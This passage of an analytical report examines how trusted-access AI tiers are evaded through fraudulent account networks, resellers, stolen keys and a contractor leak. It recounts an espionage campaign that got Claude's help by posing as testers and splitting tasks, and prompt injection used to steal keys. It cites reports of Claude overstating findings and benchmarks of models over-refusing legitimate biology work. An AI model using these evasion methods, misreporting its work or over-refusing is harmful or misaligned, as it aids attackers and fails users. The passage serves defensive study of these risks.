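An approved account can end up with someone the developer never checked if its holder lends it, sells it or has the login stolen. Developers, security companies and academics have documented a large trade in access to AI models. Most of their evidence concerns ordinary accounts, which are much easier to open than trusted-access accounts. It shows how the traders work and how quickly they replace banned accounts, but reveals little about how often trusted-access accounts are misused.

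### Networks of fraudulent accounts

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic says their purpose was distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services that resell access. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

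Anthropic identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata, technical infrastructure and, in some cases, what other firms had seen on their own platforms. It has not published the underlying data, so outsiders cannot check the attribution, which requires more inference than counting the accounts. Anthropic also benefits from the conclusion, because it competes with the accused companies and used the findings to argue for export controls on advanced chips.

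Anthropic released its next set of figures in September. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, which partly relays Bloomberg, says that Moonshot used 5,380 fraudulent accounts and held more than 23 million exchanges between May and July. Most of the accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. The American radio station WDEZ reported that Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories and called an operation linked to Alibaba the largest. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not answer CNBC's requests for comment, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*.

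If Moonshot's 5,380 accounts carried all of its traffic, each averaged about 4,300 exchanges in three months, or 46 a day. A programmer working with an AI coding tool could plausibly reach that number, so a limit on each account's volume might miss the whole network. Anthropic instead looks for thousands of similar requests spread over many accounts. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told CNBC that some organisations create tens or even hundreds of thousands of fraudulent accounts, and that a sudden appearance of many new accounts is another warning sign. He said the problem was very hard to stop completely but worth slowing down.

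An identity check would slow a network like this far more than it would slow a single attacker. If a check accepted one in ten forged documents, a network that wanted 20,000 verified accounts would have to submit about 200,000 forgeries, and the developer would almost certainly notice. Someone who wanted help with one break-in would need only one account, which would take about ten attempts on average.

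*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's report on misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, includes a biology case that shows how soon a banned user can return. OpenAI's system cards do not give this figure. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a grant application for research that would make a virus spread more easily. Anthropic traced it to a platform that let dozens of life scientists use AI models from countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. The platform sent its traffic through the United States and used a service with zero data retention, which kept the content of requests out of Anthropic's records.

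Anthropic banned the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks it was using consumer subscriptions registered under new identities to develop the platform, while its customers continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm.

This is a single case, and the operator had customers to serve and experience in evading bans, so a lone amateur might need longer. But the delay of a few days is close to the five days assumed in the theory section's example, where an attacker with two months still finished the work. The operator came back with ordinary consumer accounts, and a new trusted-tier account would probably take longer to get, unless the operator already had spare identities.

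DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* reports that some resellers set up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States to sign enterprise contracts with Anthropic or Amazon's cloud service. The Indian newspaper's story is third-hand, from The Information through South Korea's Chosun, and doesn't give the number of contracts. Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic accused MiniMax of running a proxy service through an undisclosed shell company. If these reports are right, resellers have already dealt with the kind of business paperwork that an organisation needs to apply for a higher tier.

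### Services that resell access

A relay is a service that forwards a customer's request to an AI model and returns the answer. Some relays disclose their suppliers. Others, which researchers call shadow APIs, sell access through their own accounts without revealing where the answers come from.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found shadow APIs by reading the code that researchers had published with their papers. Among papers from two large AI conferences in 2024, they identified 92 projects that used language models through an API, and 21 of these used at least one shadow API. They then searched other public code for the same addresses and found 17 services that had been used in 187 academic papers by December 2025. They could not identify the individuals who ran 15 of the 17, and only one service had a valid company registration.

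The method finds services popular with academics, so it cannot measure the criminal market. It does show that much of the demand comes from people with ordinary reasons for buying, such as high official prices or living in a country the developer does not serve. Their business helps pay for infrastructure that malicious customers can also use.

*Free tokens for sale*, a report by the login and identity software company Okta, describes more than half a dozen services selling AI access that criminals advertise on underground forums and messaging platforms. Okta considers these a fraction of the total. One of them, Poison Claude, charged 5–15% of the official price, according to The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026). Its operator pooled many accounts that held free introductory credits, such as the $100 that Amazon's cloud service offered, and sent each request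 through one of them. A configuration error revealed that the service had 881 users. A similar service had nearly 970.

Chinese-language services are more numerous and larger, Okta's researchers said in ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums*. They inferred that many customers were in China from the customers' VPN providers and most common email domain, qq.com. IBTimes UK's *Turns Out There's a Huge Black Market for Claude AI Tokens* mentions discounts of up to 93%, but that figure comes from a participant in an online forum, where others disputed parts of the explanation. Okta sells protection against fake sign-ups and stolen logins, so it gains when customers worry about this market. However, its count of Poison Claude's users is small and came from the service's own server.

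None of these published prices is for a trusted-tier account, and they are poor guides to what one would cost. A reseller can offer a 90% discount on ordinary access because somebody else pays, through free credits, flat-rate subscriptions or stolen cards. For each individual Daybreak account, the reseller would need a verified person, a paid plan and a hardware key.

Buyers also often get something other than what they paid for. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 combinations of service and model across three shadow APIs, and 11 failed a test that compares a model's answers with the known pattern of the advertised model's answers. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the shadow APIs.

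*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, at 20 relays that offered one or both. The researchers sent the same knowledge questions to each relay and to the official service. The answers differed from the official ones at seven of the ten cheaper relays and at two of the ten that charged the official price or more, though this gap could be due to chance. When they repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, seven of the 35 pairs of relay and model had changed from suspicious to normal or the reverse.

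Wu and colleagues could not see which model a relay had used, so a difference might come from changed settings or added instructions rather than a different model. They also did not choose the relays at random, but included only services open to US customers paying by credit card or PayPal, which excluded those that take only cryptocurrency.

Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service counted for the same request. Either the relays had added hidden text or they were inflating the bill. If a relay adds or rewrites text, the developer's monitoring analyses the relay's version of the request instead of the user's. Okta points out that the relay's operator can also read everything sent through it. A security team that used a relay might reveal unpatched flaws in its own systems to a stranger.

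Criminal adverts for special "hacker AI" are even less reliable. The Russian newspaper report *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (Vedomosti, 2026) describes a study of the WormGPT service by the security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University. The service ran on Mistral-7B, a small model that anyone can download, and the self-changing viruses it promised did not exist. About 200 of its more than 4,000 registered accounts had paid subscriptions. An analyst quoted in the report said that someone who buys a tool for cyberattacks is unlikely to go to the police for a refund. Buyers of verified Daybreak or Claude accounts would have the same problem, so an advert for such an account would not prove that the seller had one.

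### Stolen keys and sessions

Thieves can copy an API key or a session token, the small file that keeps a user signed in, to gain access without opening or buying an account. A thief with a working session token may not need the password or the second login factor.

Anthropic's September report describes two campaigns that used stolen keys. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month, entirely on stolen keys. The attacker searched publicly available software packages for exposed keys and spread the work over several keys so that the traffic blended in with that of the legitimate owners. In the other campaign, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

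Anthropic says that thieves stole the keys from its customers and did not break into its own systems. Outsiders can't verify this claim, which protects Anthropic's reputation, but customers do often leave keys in published code. Anthropic also says that thieves sell keys to brokers, who supply resellers, and that the resellers use each key until its allowance runs out. In *Inside the underground market for AI access*, Kirk (2026) reports that Okta's threat intelligence director also describes criminals who hijack AI accounts and resell the access.

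Some resellers steal from their own customers. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group offered cheap Claude access, secretly sent the requests to a different model, and installed software that stole the customers' real Claude logins. In a similar scheme, the malicious software stayed on the victim's computer and sent the thief each new session, so replacing a stolen credential achieves little while the computer is still infected.

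The security company Bitsight followed 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) reports that Bitsight found an automated attack tool whose buyers supply stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys, so the keys' owners pay for the attacks. Bitsight could not verify the seller's claim of 1,072 findings on 199 machines. Bitsight counted what people discussed, and it sells threat intelligence, so its figures are better evidence of interest than of successful attacks. It also saw a sharp rise in discussion of models that criminals can download and run without a provider. If these models become good enough, some attackers will no longer need stolen accounts.

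Stolen logins in general are cheap. Help Net Security's *Criminal marketplace sells infostealer logs with AI-written profiles of their owners* (2026) describes a shop that sells passwords and session data from infected computers. Prices start at $0.25, but buyers must first deposit at least $100. One entry, for a computer at a Canadian eye clinic, cost $10. Each computer is listed with an AI-written profile of its owner, including where they seem to work, and buyers can search the profiles in plain language.

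Hudson Rock, the security company that found the shop, confirmed that some of the data came from computers infected within the previous 24 hours. It did not confirm any completed purchases or the operator's claim to hold tens of millions of records. The report does not mention AI accounts, but searching by employer could make security firms' staff easier to target. A thief with one approved member's session would get past the identity check for a few dollars, but the account's other controls would still apply.

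### What is known about trusted-tier accounts

No developer appears to have published a count of trusted-tier accounts that were sold, lent or stolen. Apart from the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview, described in the next section, the public evidence is mostly of attempts and warnings.

Anthropic said in February that people setting up fraudulent accounts most commonly exploited security research programs, educational accounts and start-up programs, and that it had strengthened verification for all three. This suggests that an offer meant for security researchers attracted impostors even before the current tiers existed. Anthropic did not say how many fraudulent accounts came through each route or what the research accounts unlocked, and some impostors may have wanted only free or discounted use.

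In September Anthropic wrote that some groups were trying to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programs. Its clearest example is a Russian-speaking group that used malicious instructions to trick an AI vendor's automated testing system into handing over its API keys. The group then tried similar methods on about 30 AI companies in four days. Its stated goal was to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but all of its more than a dozen attempts failed.

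Except for one distillation case, the September report found no misuse of Claude Fable or Mythos models. The restrictions may have kept attackers out, or Anthropic may have missed some misuse. The report also covered only the eight months ending in August, when thieves had far fewer Mythos accounts to target than after October, when Anthropic opened the models to individual members of its verification program.

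The report also describes an attacker who broke into two companies, extorted them, and claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from them as well. Anthropic lets Defense Access applicants support their case with a public bug bounty profile. If the attacker's claim is true, a profile showing real skill and real payments can still belong to a criminal.

The group that pursued the unreleased model had also attacked identity checks on other kinds of services. It sent victims to fake verification pages, where they completed a real identity check while the group captured the verified session and their documents.

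### Which control addresses which route

The table shows how the controls in the OpenAI and Anthropic programs apply to each of the main routes. The entries are based on how each control works, because neither company has published tests of the controls against these routes. Not every program has every control. For example, OpenAI requires a network allowlist (a list of approved internet addresses) only for GPT-6 Cyber.

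| Route | Hardware key | Expiring API keys | Seat limit | Network allowlist | Data retention | Behaviour monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for a login | Stops it in most cases | No effect | No effect | Blocks use from other networks | Helps to establish what the thief did | May notice a change in work or device |
| Copied API key | No effect | Limits how long the key works | No effect | Blocks use from other networks | Helps to establish what the thief did | May notice unusual requests |
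| Lent login | The borrower also needs the key or a signed-in device | No effect | Does not detect a shared seat | Blocks a borrower on another network | Keeps evidence | Main control |
| Sold account | The buyer also needs the key or a signed-in device | Little effect; the holder can supply new keys | Caps the accounts one organisation can sell | Blocks a buyer on another network | Keeps evidence | Main control |
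| Dishonest employee | No effect | No effect | Reduces the number of people who could misuse access | No effect from the office | Keeps evidence | Main control |
| Customer product that passes requests through | No effect | No effect | No effect on the product's users | No effect; requests come from the approved server | Shows the requests, perhaps not who made them | Main control |

Hardware keys protect only the login, so a thief who copies a session token afterwards can bypass them. OpenAI's Advanced Account Security setting is not available for accounts that a company manages centrally, so those accounts rely on the company's own login system for protection.

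Keys that expired after seven days would have interrupted both campaigns that Anthropic described. The thieves who used one key for three weeks would have needed at least three, and the month-long campaign would have needed at least five. A key left in a published app would stop working within a week, perhaps before anyone found it. But a thief who still controls the computer or server that receives the new keys can copy the next one.

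A network allowlist is stronger against copied keys, because a key works only from approved addresses. A thief would have to send requests through the approved organisation's network. ShinyHunters affiliates were inside companies' systems when they stole AI keys, and an attacker in that position might still be able to do this.

### When the holder is willing

Login controls depend on the approved person wanting to keep others out. A phishing victim's hardware key blocks the thief because the victim did not mean to share access. Someone selling access can press the key, sign in and leave the computer to the buyer. The developer then sees the right account, key and device.

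The holder can also keep the account and sell the answers. A buyer sends a question by private message, and the holder types it into the model and sends back the reply. Nobody else signs in, so even a perfect login check would find nothing wrong, and the seat count and network address look normal. A dishonest employee who passes answers to an outsider leaves the same record.

Hardware keys still make it harder for a seller to deny involvement. Anthropic notes that stolen credentials give a thief cover, because the activity appears to come from the legitimate owner. A willing seller can also claim that someone stole the account, which is easy to believe if it was protected by a password. If the account required a key that nobody can copy, the seller would have to explain how a stranger got the key or claim that malware copied a session. That may deter a respectable professional from selling.

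The developer can then detect the misuse only from the requests. Anthropic caught the distillation networks because their coordinated accounts sent huge numbers of repetitive requests, but a single lent account produces no such pattern. The developer would have to notice that the requests no longer fit the account holder, for example because they are in a different language, arrive at unusual hours or concern a kind of system not mentioned in the application. Penetration testers change targets with every client, so such changes are hard to interpret. If testers declared the clients or systems for each job, the developer could compare the requests with that list, but testing firms would have to reveal confidential contracts.

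Monitoring also takes time to catch misuse. If an alarm has a 50% chance of exposing a misused account within a month, and is equally likely to do so on any day, the chance of exposure is about 7% over three days and 88% over three months. A seller with regular customers is therefore much more likely to be caught than someone who borrows an account for a weekend. Against short-term misuse, the developer has to rely on the filters that stay active in the tier, and without data retention it can't review the requests afterwards.

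Products that pass their users' requests to an AI model can hide thousands of people behind one approved customer. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms and judged none adequate when the company running such a product has the resources of a state.

Moonshot's conduct, as Anthropic describes it, shows the problem on ordinary accounts. The company forwarded some questions from users of its Kimi chatbot to Claude without their knowledge, including nearly 300,000 in one ten-day period. Anthropic could still learn a good deal from the content. In one request, according to Free Press Journal, a user whom Anthropic judged likely to be linked to the Chinese military asked whether a person tracked across hundreds of surveillance cameras was behaving abnormally. The accounts were fraudulent, so checking the account holder's identity would not have identified this user. But reading the requests also exposed private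 material from Kimi users who had never agreed to send anything to Anthropic.

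## Reported failures: three cases

In the first case, a small online group reportedly began using Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, although the company had withheld the model because it judged it too dangerous for general release. The second case is an error in OpenAI's verification process. In the third, the operators of an espionage campaign told Claude they were legitimate security testers.

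### A restricted model reached through a contractor

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it would share the model only with the roughly 50 organisations in Project Glasswing, for defensive work. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the group meets in a private Discord channel and gathers information about unreleased AI models.

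Several outlets that retold Bloomberg's story agree that the group had help from someone who worked for an Anthropic contractor, but they differ on what that help was. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group used this person's login. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, writes that the contractor's access let the group guess where the model was, using information from an earlier data leak at Mercor, an AI training start-up. The news site VKTR adds that the group tried several approaches before one worked.

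The two explanations call for different ways to prevent a repeat, though both could be true. If the group used a valid login, the case resembles a lent account, and the vendor needed better control over who was using each login. If people inside the vendor's environment could reach the model just by finding it, the vendor was not checking whether each person was entitled to use that model.

The table separates what others reported from what Anthropic said in its April statements to Bloomberg and CBS News.

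| Claim | Basis | Anthropic's statements |
|---|---|---|
| The group used Mythos Preview | Screenshots and a live demonstration for Bloomberg | It was investigating a report of this |
| Access began on 7 April | The group's word; one unnamed person and documents that Bloomberg saw | Not addressed |
| A contractor's worker was involved | Bloomberg's reporting | Mentioned a vendor's environment, but no person |
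| The group still had access when Bloomberg published | Bloomberg's reporting | Not addressed |
| The group did nothing harmful | Bloomberg's reporting; the group described its motive as curiosity | Not addressed |
| Anthropic's own systems were unaffected | Anthropic | It had found no evidence of any effect |

The demonstration is good evidence that the group had access, but much weaker evidence of when that access began or what the group had done with the model since then.

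Anthropic confirmed the investigation to CBS News (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*) on 22 April, the day after Bloomberg's report. It said it had not so far detected any breach outside the vendor's environment. That finding is preliminary and comes from a company with a lot at stake. The Next Web points out that Anthropic was then suing the US Department of Defense, which had blacklisted it as a supply-chain risk, in a dispute over how safely Anthropic's AI can be controlled.

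Schappert (2026), in *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking*, instead dates the access to February, "the same day of its debut". This is almost certainly a mistake, because the model debuted on 7 April, and Tech Brew's *Random Discord group got Anthropic Mythos before CISA* (2026) reports that the group itself gave Bloomberg that date. If Tech Brew's title is right, an unvetted group had the model before CISA, the US government's civilian cyber defence agency and one of the organisations with the best claim to it.

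### Whose check failed

The weak point was a supplier to Anthropic. Anthropic uses a small number of outside vendors to help develop its models, according to CBS News, and those vendors' staff don't go through the checks that customers do. Nobody in the group applied to Glasswing, forged a document or set up a company, so no customer check was defeated, and stricter verification of Glasswing's members would have made no difference.

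David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. Any program that admits large organisations runs that risk, but Bloomberg reported a different route. Lindner also said that if a Discord group had got in, China must have done so already. That is a guess, and the incident provides no direct evidence for it.

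The Decoder reports that the group chose to use the model for harmless tasks, which is apparently why the harm was small. Causing more harm would not have required much skill. The Next Web reports that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos to find serious flaws overnight and had working exploits by morning.

Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access", which suggests that it learnt of the access from journalists. If so, its monitoring missed two weeks of regular use of one of its most closely guarded models. Harmless requests would not set off a filter built to detect cyberattacks. To catch the group, Anthropic or the vendor would have had to check who was using the model, for instance by comparing users with a list of the people assigned to work on it.

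Anthropic's September misuse report described no attacks carried out with Mythos models, which is consistent with the group's own account. But Anthropic might not count unauthorised use for harmless tasks as misuse, so the report doesn't establish what the group did.

### OpenAI withdraws approvals it had given

On 19 August 2026, people who had passed OpenAI's checks for Daybreak Blue found that they had lost access. Several reported in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, that they had received no warning and that the verification page prompted them to start again as if they had never applied. One had been approved on 11 August, another had had access for more than a month, and a third had had it for a single day.

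OpenAI replied in the thread that a technical issue had ended access for "a limited set of users", who would have to verify again. It emailed them instructions and apologised. On its help page, OpenAI wrote that it had fixed a technical fault in its verification process and had withdrawn Blue access from the affected individual accounts. It called this its own error. It warned that it would judge new applications under its current requirements and that reapplying did not guarantee approval.

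These statements do not make clear whether OpenAI withdrew approvals from people it should have refused or checked further, or whether the fault removed access from people it had properly approved. In the first case, unsuitable people could have been using the looser safeguards for weeks. In the second, the program was no less secure, but honest researchers wrongly lost access.

The help page fits the first reading better. OpenAI says it corrected the process and removed the access, which sounds like a deliberate decision about approvals it no longer trusted. If it had deleted valid approvals by accident, the obvious remedy would have been to restore them from its records, but it asked people to apply again. It also told everyone whose access had not changed that they didn't need to verify again, so it evidently knew which accounts the fault had affected.

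The forum reply fits the second reading better, because it describes a technical issue that itself seems to have ended the access. A third possibility is that OpenAI lost or failed to record part of the evidence behind some approvals. It would then have been unable to tell which of the affected people had qualified, and rechecking them all would have been reasonable even if most had done nothing wrong.

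The second round of checks also seems to have had faults. Some users who followed OpenAI's link got an error before they could begin. One user reported failing the new identity check even though OpenAI's system still listed the account and subscription as eligible. Another said the check failed three times and then locked. The user who had been approved for more than a month reports in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) that support staff confirmed the technical issue had caused the loss of access and told the user to reapply. The new check found the user ineligible, and support said it could neither change that result nor restore the earlier approval.

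The user who was approved in July and refused in August may have been wrongly approved the first time or wrongly refused the second. The account and email address were the same both times, but the system may have applied different rules. People who regained access quickly had less reason to post about it, so these reports can't show what share of the affected users OpenAI eventually turned away.

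If OpenAI did approve the wrong people, the damage would depend on what they wanted to do. Judging by OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, an attacker with Blue access would have gotten a lot of help demonstrating exploits but very little with the most advanced requests.

Even so, most of the people affected were probably honest. Suppose OpenAI had approved 500 people with no effective check, and one applicant in 1,000 was malicious, as in the example in the theory section. The expected number of attackers among them would be 0.5. The number would be much higher if attackers had discovered the fault and told each other, because more of them would have applied while it lasted. OpenAI did not say how many accounts were affected, and the same explanation was still on its help page in November.

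### Spies who said they were testers

The third case predates the current cyber programs. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a campaign by a group it called GTG-1002, which it judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

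Claude's training should have made it refuse. Anthropic says the operators got round this by splitting the attacks into small tasks that looked innocent on their own and by lying about who was asking. In Anthropic's shorter account, they told Claude that it was an employee of a legitimate cybersecurity firm doing defensive testing. In the full report, they said that they themselves worked for such firms. Either way, Claude was led to believe that the work was authorised, and it had no means of checking.

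Anthropic could read the false story in its own records, so that part of its account is better supported than the attribution to China, which required inference. Outsiders have been able to check little of the account, though. Anthropic did not name the victims, and security researchers complained that it had not published the technical details that would let other companies look for the same intruders. It also corrected its description of the campaign's speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. Claude was less reliable than the 80–90% figure suggests, because it sometimes claimed to have found login details that did not work or presented public information as secret.

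The students in *Defensive Refusal Bias* got the opposite result when they claimed permission, but they sent single requests to older models, while the GTG-1002 operators kept up a role over a long operation and disguised the tasks. Anthropic's account doesn't establish how much of the operators' success came from the role and how much from splitting up the work. The small tasks might have got through without the role.

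The operators could easily make up their story. Under Anthropic's current rules, a group that claimed to be a testing firm would have to prove it before Anthropic loosened the filters. That would be a real obstacle, but a state could use a genuine security company under its influence, or place someone inside one. Approval would then have made GTG-1002 harder to catch. Anthropic noticed the campaign because its sustained activity eventually looked like an attack. Authorised testers also probe networks, build exploits and collect passwords, so the same activity from an approved firm would have looked like normal work. The clearest remaining sign would have been the targets, because no honest firm would have had permission from all 30 organisations, but Anthropic's rules would not have given its reviewers a list of authorised targets to check.

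### How often this happens

The three cases became public because the Discord group showed a journalist what it could do, OpenAI's users complained in a public forum, and Anthropic chose to publish. An impostor who joins a trusted-access tier with a forged passport or a shell organisation and then keeps quiet would not be exposed in any of these ways. None of the three cases involves such an impostor, but that is very weak evidence that there are none.

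These three cases aren't enough to calculate a failure rate. That would require the number of approved accounts, which neither company publishes, and the chance that a failure becomes known, which neither can easily estimate. A single known case suggests about ten failures in total if one in ten comes to light, but about a thousand if one in a thousand does. The cases do show that a restricted model can leak through a developer's supplier, that a developer can lose confidence in approvals it has already given, and that a model can be persuaded to help spies who claim to be testers.

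## What the tiers give and cost legitimate users

Developers accept some impostors in a trusted-access tier because they expect honest members to gain more than attackers. How much honest members gain depends on how often the public models refuse their requests, what they achieve once the refusals stop, and how soon attackers get similar tools elsewhere.

### Refusals of ordinary security and biology work

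In the student competition described in the first section, Campbell and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the defenders' requests, GPT-4o 10.2%, and Llama 3.3, a model anyone can download, 6.6%. Requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the rest. But a program that predicted refusals from sensitive words and claims of permission did little better than guessing, while one that used the meaning of the whole request was much more accurate. The models evidently responded to how closely a request resembled a harmful one, and much defensive work resembles an attack.

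A student can rephrase a refused question, but an automated agent investigating a break-in on its own may stop. Refusals therefore do more harm as defenders give agents longer jobs. If each step of a ten-step job had a 5% chance of refusal, and one refusal ended the job, about 40% of jobs would fail.

In biology, the more recent *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differed mainly in the target protein. One version asked for a new protein that would bind to a human protein with no biosecurity warning attached, such as EGFR. Another used a protein from a dangerous or high-priority pathogen, and the third used a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. The researchers sent each request five times through ordinary accounts in May 2026.

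| Model | Refusals, human protein | Refusals, most tightly controlled targets |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% |

Refusals of the harmless version more than doubled from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. Opus 4.6 already refused every request about the most tightly controlled targets, so Opus 4.7's added strictness gained nothing there. Grok 4.20 best distinguished between the versions of the requests. Grok 4.20, GPT-5.5 and the Claude models each refused all 15 openly harmful requests in a separate set. Grok answered nearly a fifth of the requests about the most tightly controlled targets, but those requests kept a legitimate research purpose, so answering them was not necessarily a mistake.

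Nearly all refusals from Claude models cited a safety policy as the reason. Weidener and colleagues therefore interpret their result as measuring Anthropic's whole service, including its filters, rather than the model's own judgement.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) distinguished refusals by developers' filters from refusals by the models themselves. It tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks that hid a danger, for example in an attached file containing a toxin's protein sequence. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the dangerous ones, and nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often. Most refusals came from the developer's filter before the model began to reason, and the researchers think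 the filters were responding to technical words. A biologist who wrote plainly about a toxin to design an antidote was more likely to be refused than someone who did not mention the toxin in the text.

Wintermute and colleagues point out that some of the routine tasks carried some risk, so the ideal refusal rate on them may not be zero. But journals had already published the methods.

*BioTIER* reports more favourable results. Across 52 models, it found that a model could refuse more of the dangerous questions without refusing more of the harmless ones, and most models answered the large majority of the harmless ones. The results may differ because *BioTIER* asks questions about biology, while the other two studies ask for work that a professional would use, such as a designed protein or an analysed data file. Current filters may therefore interfere more with doing biology than with learning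 about it.

### What approval changes

In cybersecurity, the developers' own tests leave little doubt that approval reduces refusals. With Daybreak Blue, GPT-6 Astra went from completing almost none of OpenAI's exploit-demonstration tasks to completing nine in ten. How much approval helps depends on the tier and on whether the developer has trained a model for it. One example OpenAI published was a request for a tool that would bypass a Mac's protection of saved passwords and read a browser's cookies. GPT-5.6-Cyber wrote the tool, but the previous cyber model refused, even for Daybreak Red customers. Security researchers had complained to OpenAI about persistent refusals from that older model, so approved users can still face many.

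For biology, neither Weidener nor Wintermute and their colleagues tested an approved account, but Wintermute and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how often one would be refused. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself refused another 4%, or about 1 in 15 of the tasks that reached it. If a tier removed the filter and the model refused the previously blocked tasks at the same rate, the total share refused would fall from 44% to about 7%. The true figure would probably be higher, because the filter had presumably blocked the tasks that looked most dangerous.

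Developers can also reduce refusals for everyone without checking IDs, as Anthropic did in August when it retuned Fable 5's biology filter. A tier should therefore be compared with a public model that has a well-tuned filter, and by that comparison it offers less to students and patients. But professionals need a tier because the updated filter still blocks much of their work. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts 149 of the benchmark's questions in the band meant only for verified researchers, and retuning a public filter could not open those questions to researchers alone.

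Nobody appears to have surveyed approved members about whether the tiers help them. Based on interviews about AI tools in biology, NTI (2026), the nonprofit for which Carter and Butchello wrote their managed-access proposal, reported that some companies' policies are slowing public access to AI agents that run biological software. Most other accounts come from people with a reason to praise or complain. One customer OpenAI chose to quote, the chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps, says that GPT-5.6-Cyber finished in under a day work that earlier models had not finished in weeks of occasional effort. The people who post on OpenAI's user forum are mostly those the system has turned away.

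### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The largest figure credited to verified users, 129,000 vulnerabilities, comes from Anthropic's survey of Glasswing partners and relies on the partners' own counts. Outsiders have checked part of Anthropic's separate count of flaws in open-source software. Anthropic said in May that Claude Mythos Preview had found 23,019 possible flaws in this software and had rated 6,202 of them as serious. Six independent security firms, with a little help from Anthropic, examined 1,752 of the serious ones. They confirmed that 90.6% were real but rated only 62.4% as serious.

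Few of these flaws have been repaired. According to SOFX, a news site, maintainers had patched 97 by late May. The security company VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public record five months after Glasswing began and found 202 fixed, or 0.8% of the total. Only 9.8% of the findings had reached maintainers. Even with Mythos, someone has to confirm each flaw, report it and write a repair. The record doesn't appear to cover the partners' own products, where a company can find and fix a flaw without waiting for a volunteer. Cloudflare, for example, reported 2,000 flaws in its own code.

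Anthropic responded in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) by announcing $35 million in credits for organisations that patch open-source software or automate parts of the job. It had earlier given $4 million in direct donations. The credits pay for more use of Claude, so they help only if Claude can relieve the shortage of reviewers.

None of these counts shows what the same people would have found with a public model. One paper has tried to estimate this, according to a social media post that Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reproduces. The paper follows 13 large American companies, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, that received Mythos Preview in April. Compared with 267 Chinese technology firms, which cannot join, the 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws, or roughly 36 extra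 per company each month on a base of 29. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the gain was about 40%, which would be about 12 extra flaws a month on the same base.

The smaller figure is probably the better guide, because large firms outside China resemble the 13 more closely and could buy other strong models. It may still be too high, because Anthropic picked the 13, and a company with a good security team might have improved faster than its peers anyway. The paper also counts disclosed flaws, not prevented attacks. But a gain of 40% would be substantial, and the companies' own security teams reportedly went from finding about 4 flaws a month to 32. The independent bug hunters who had worked on those companies' code moved to other companies' software, so some of the benefit may have reached firms outside the program.

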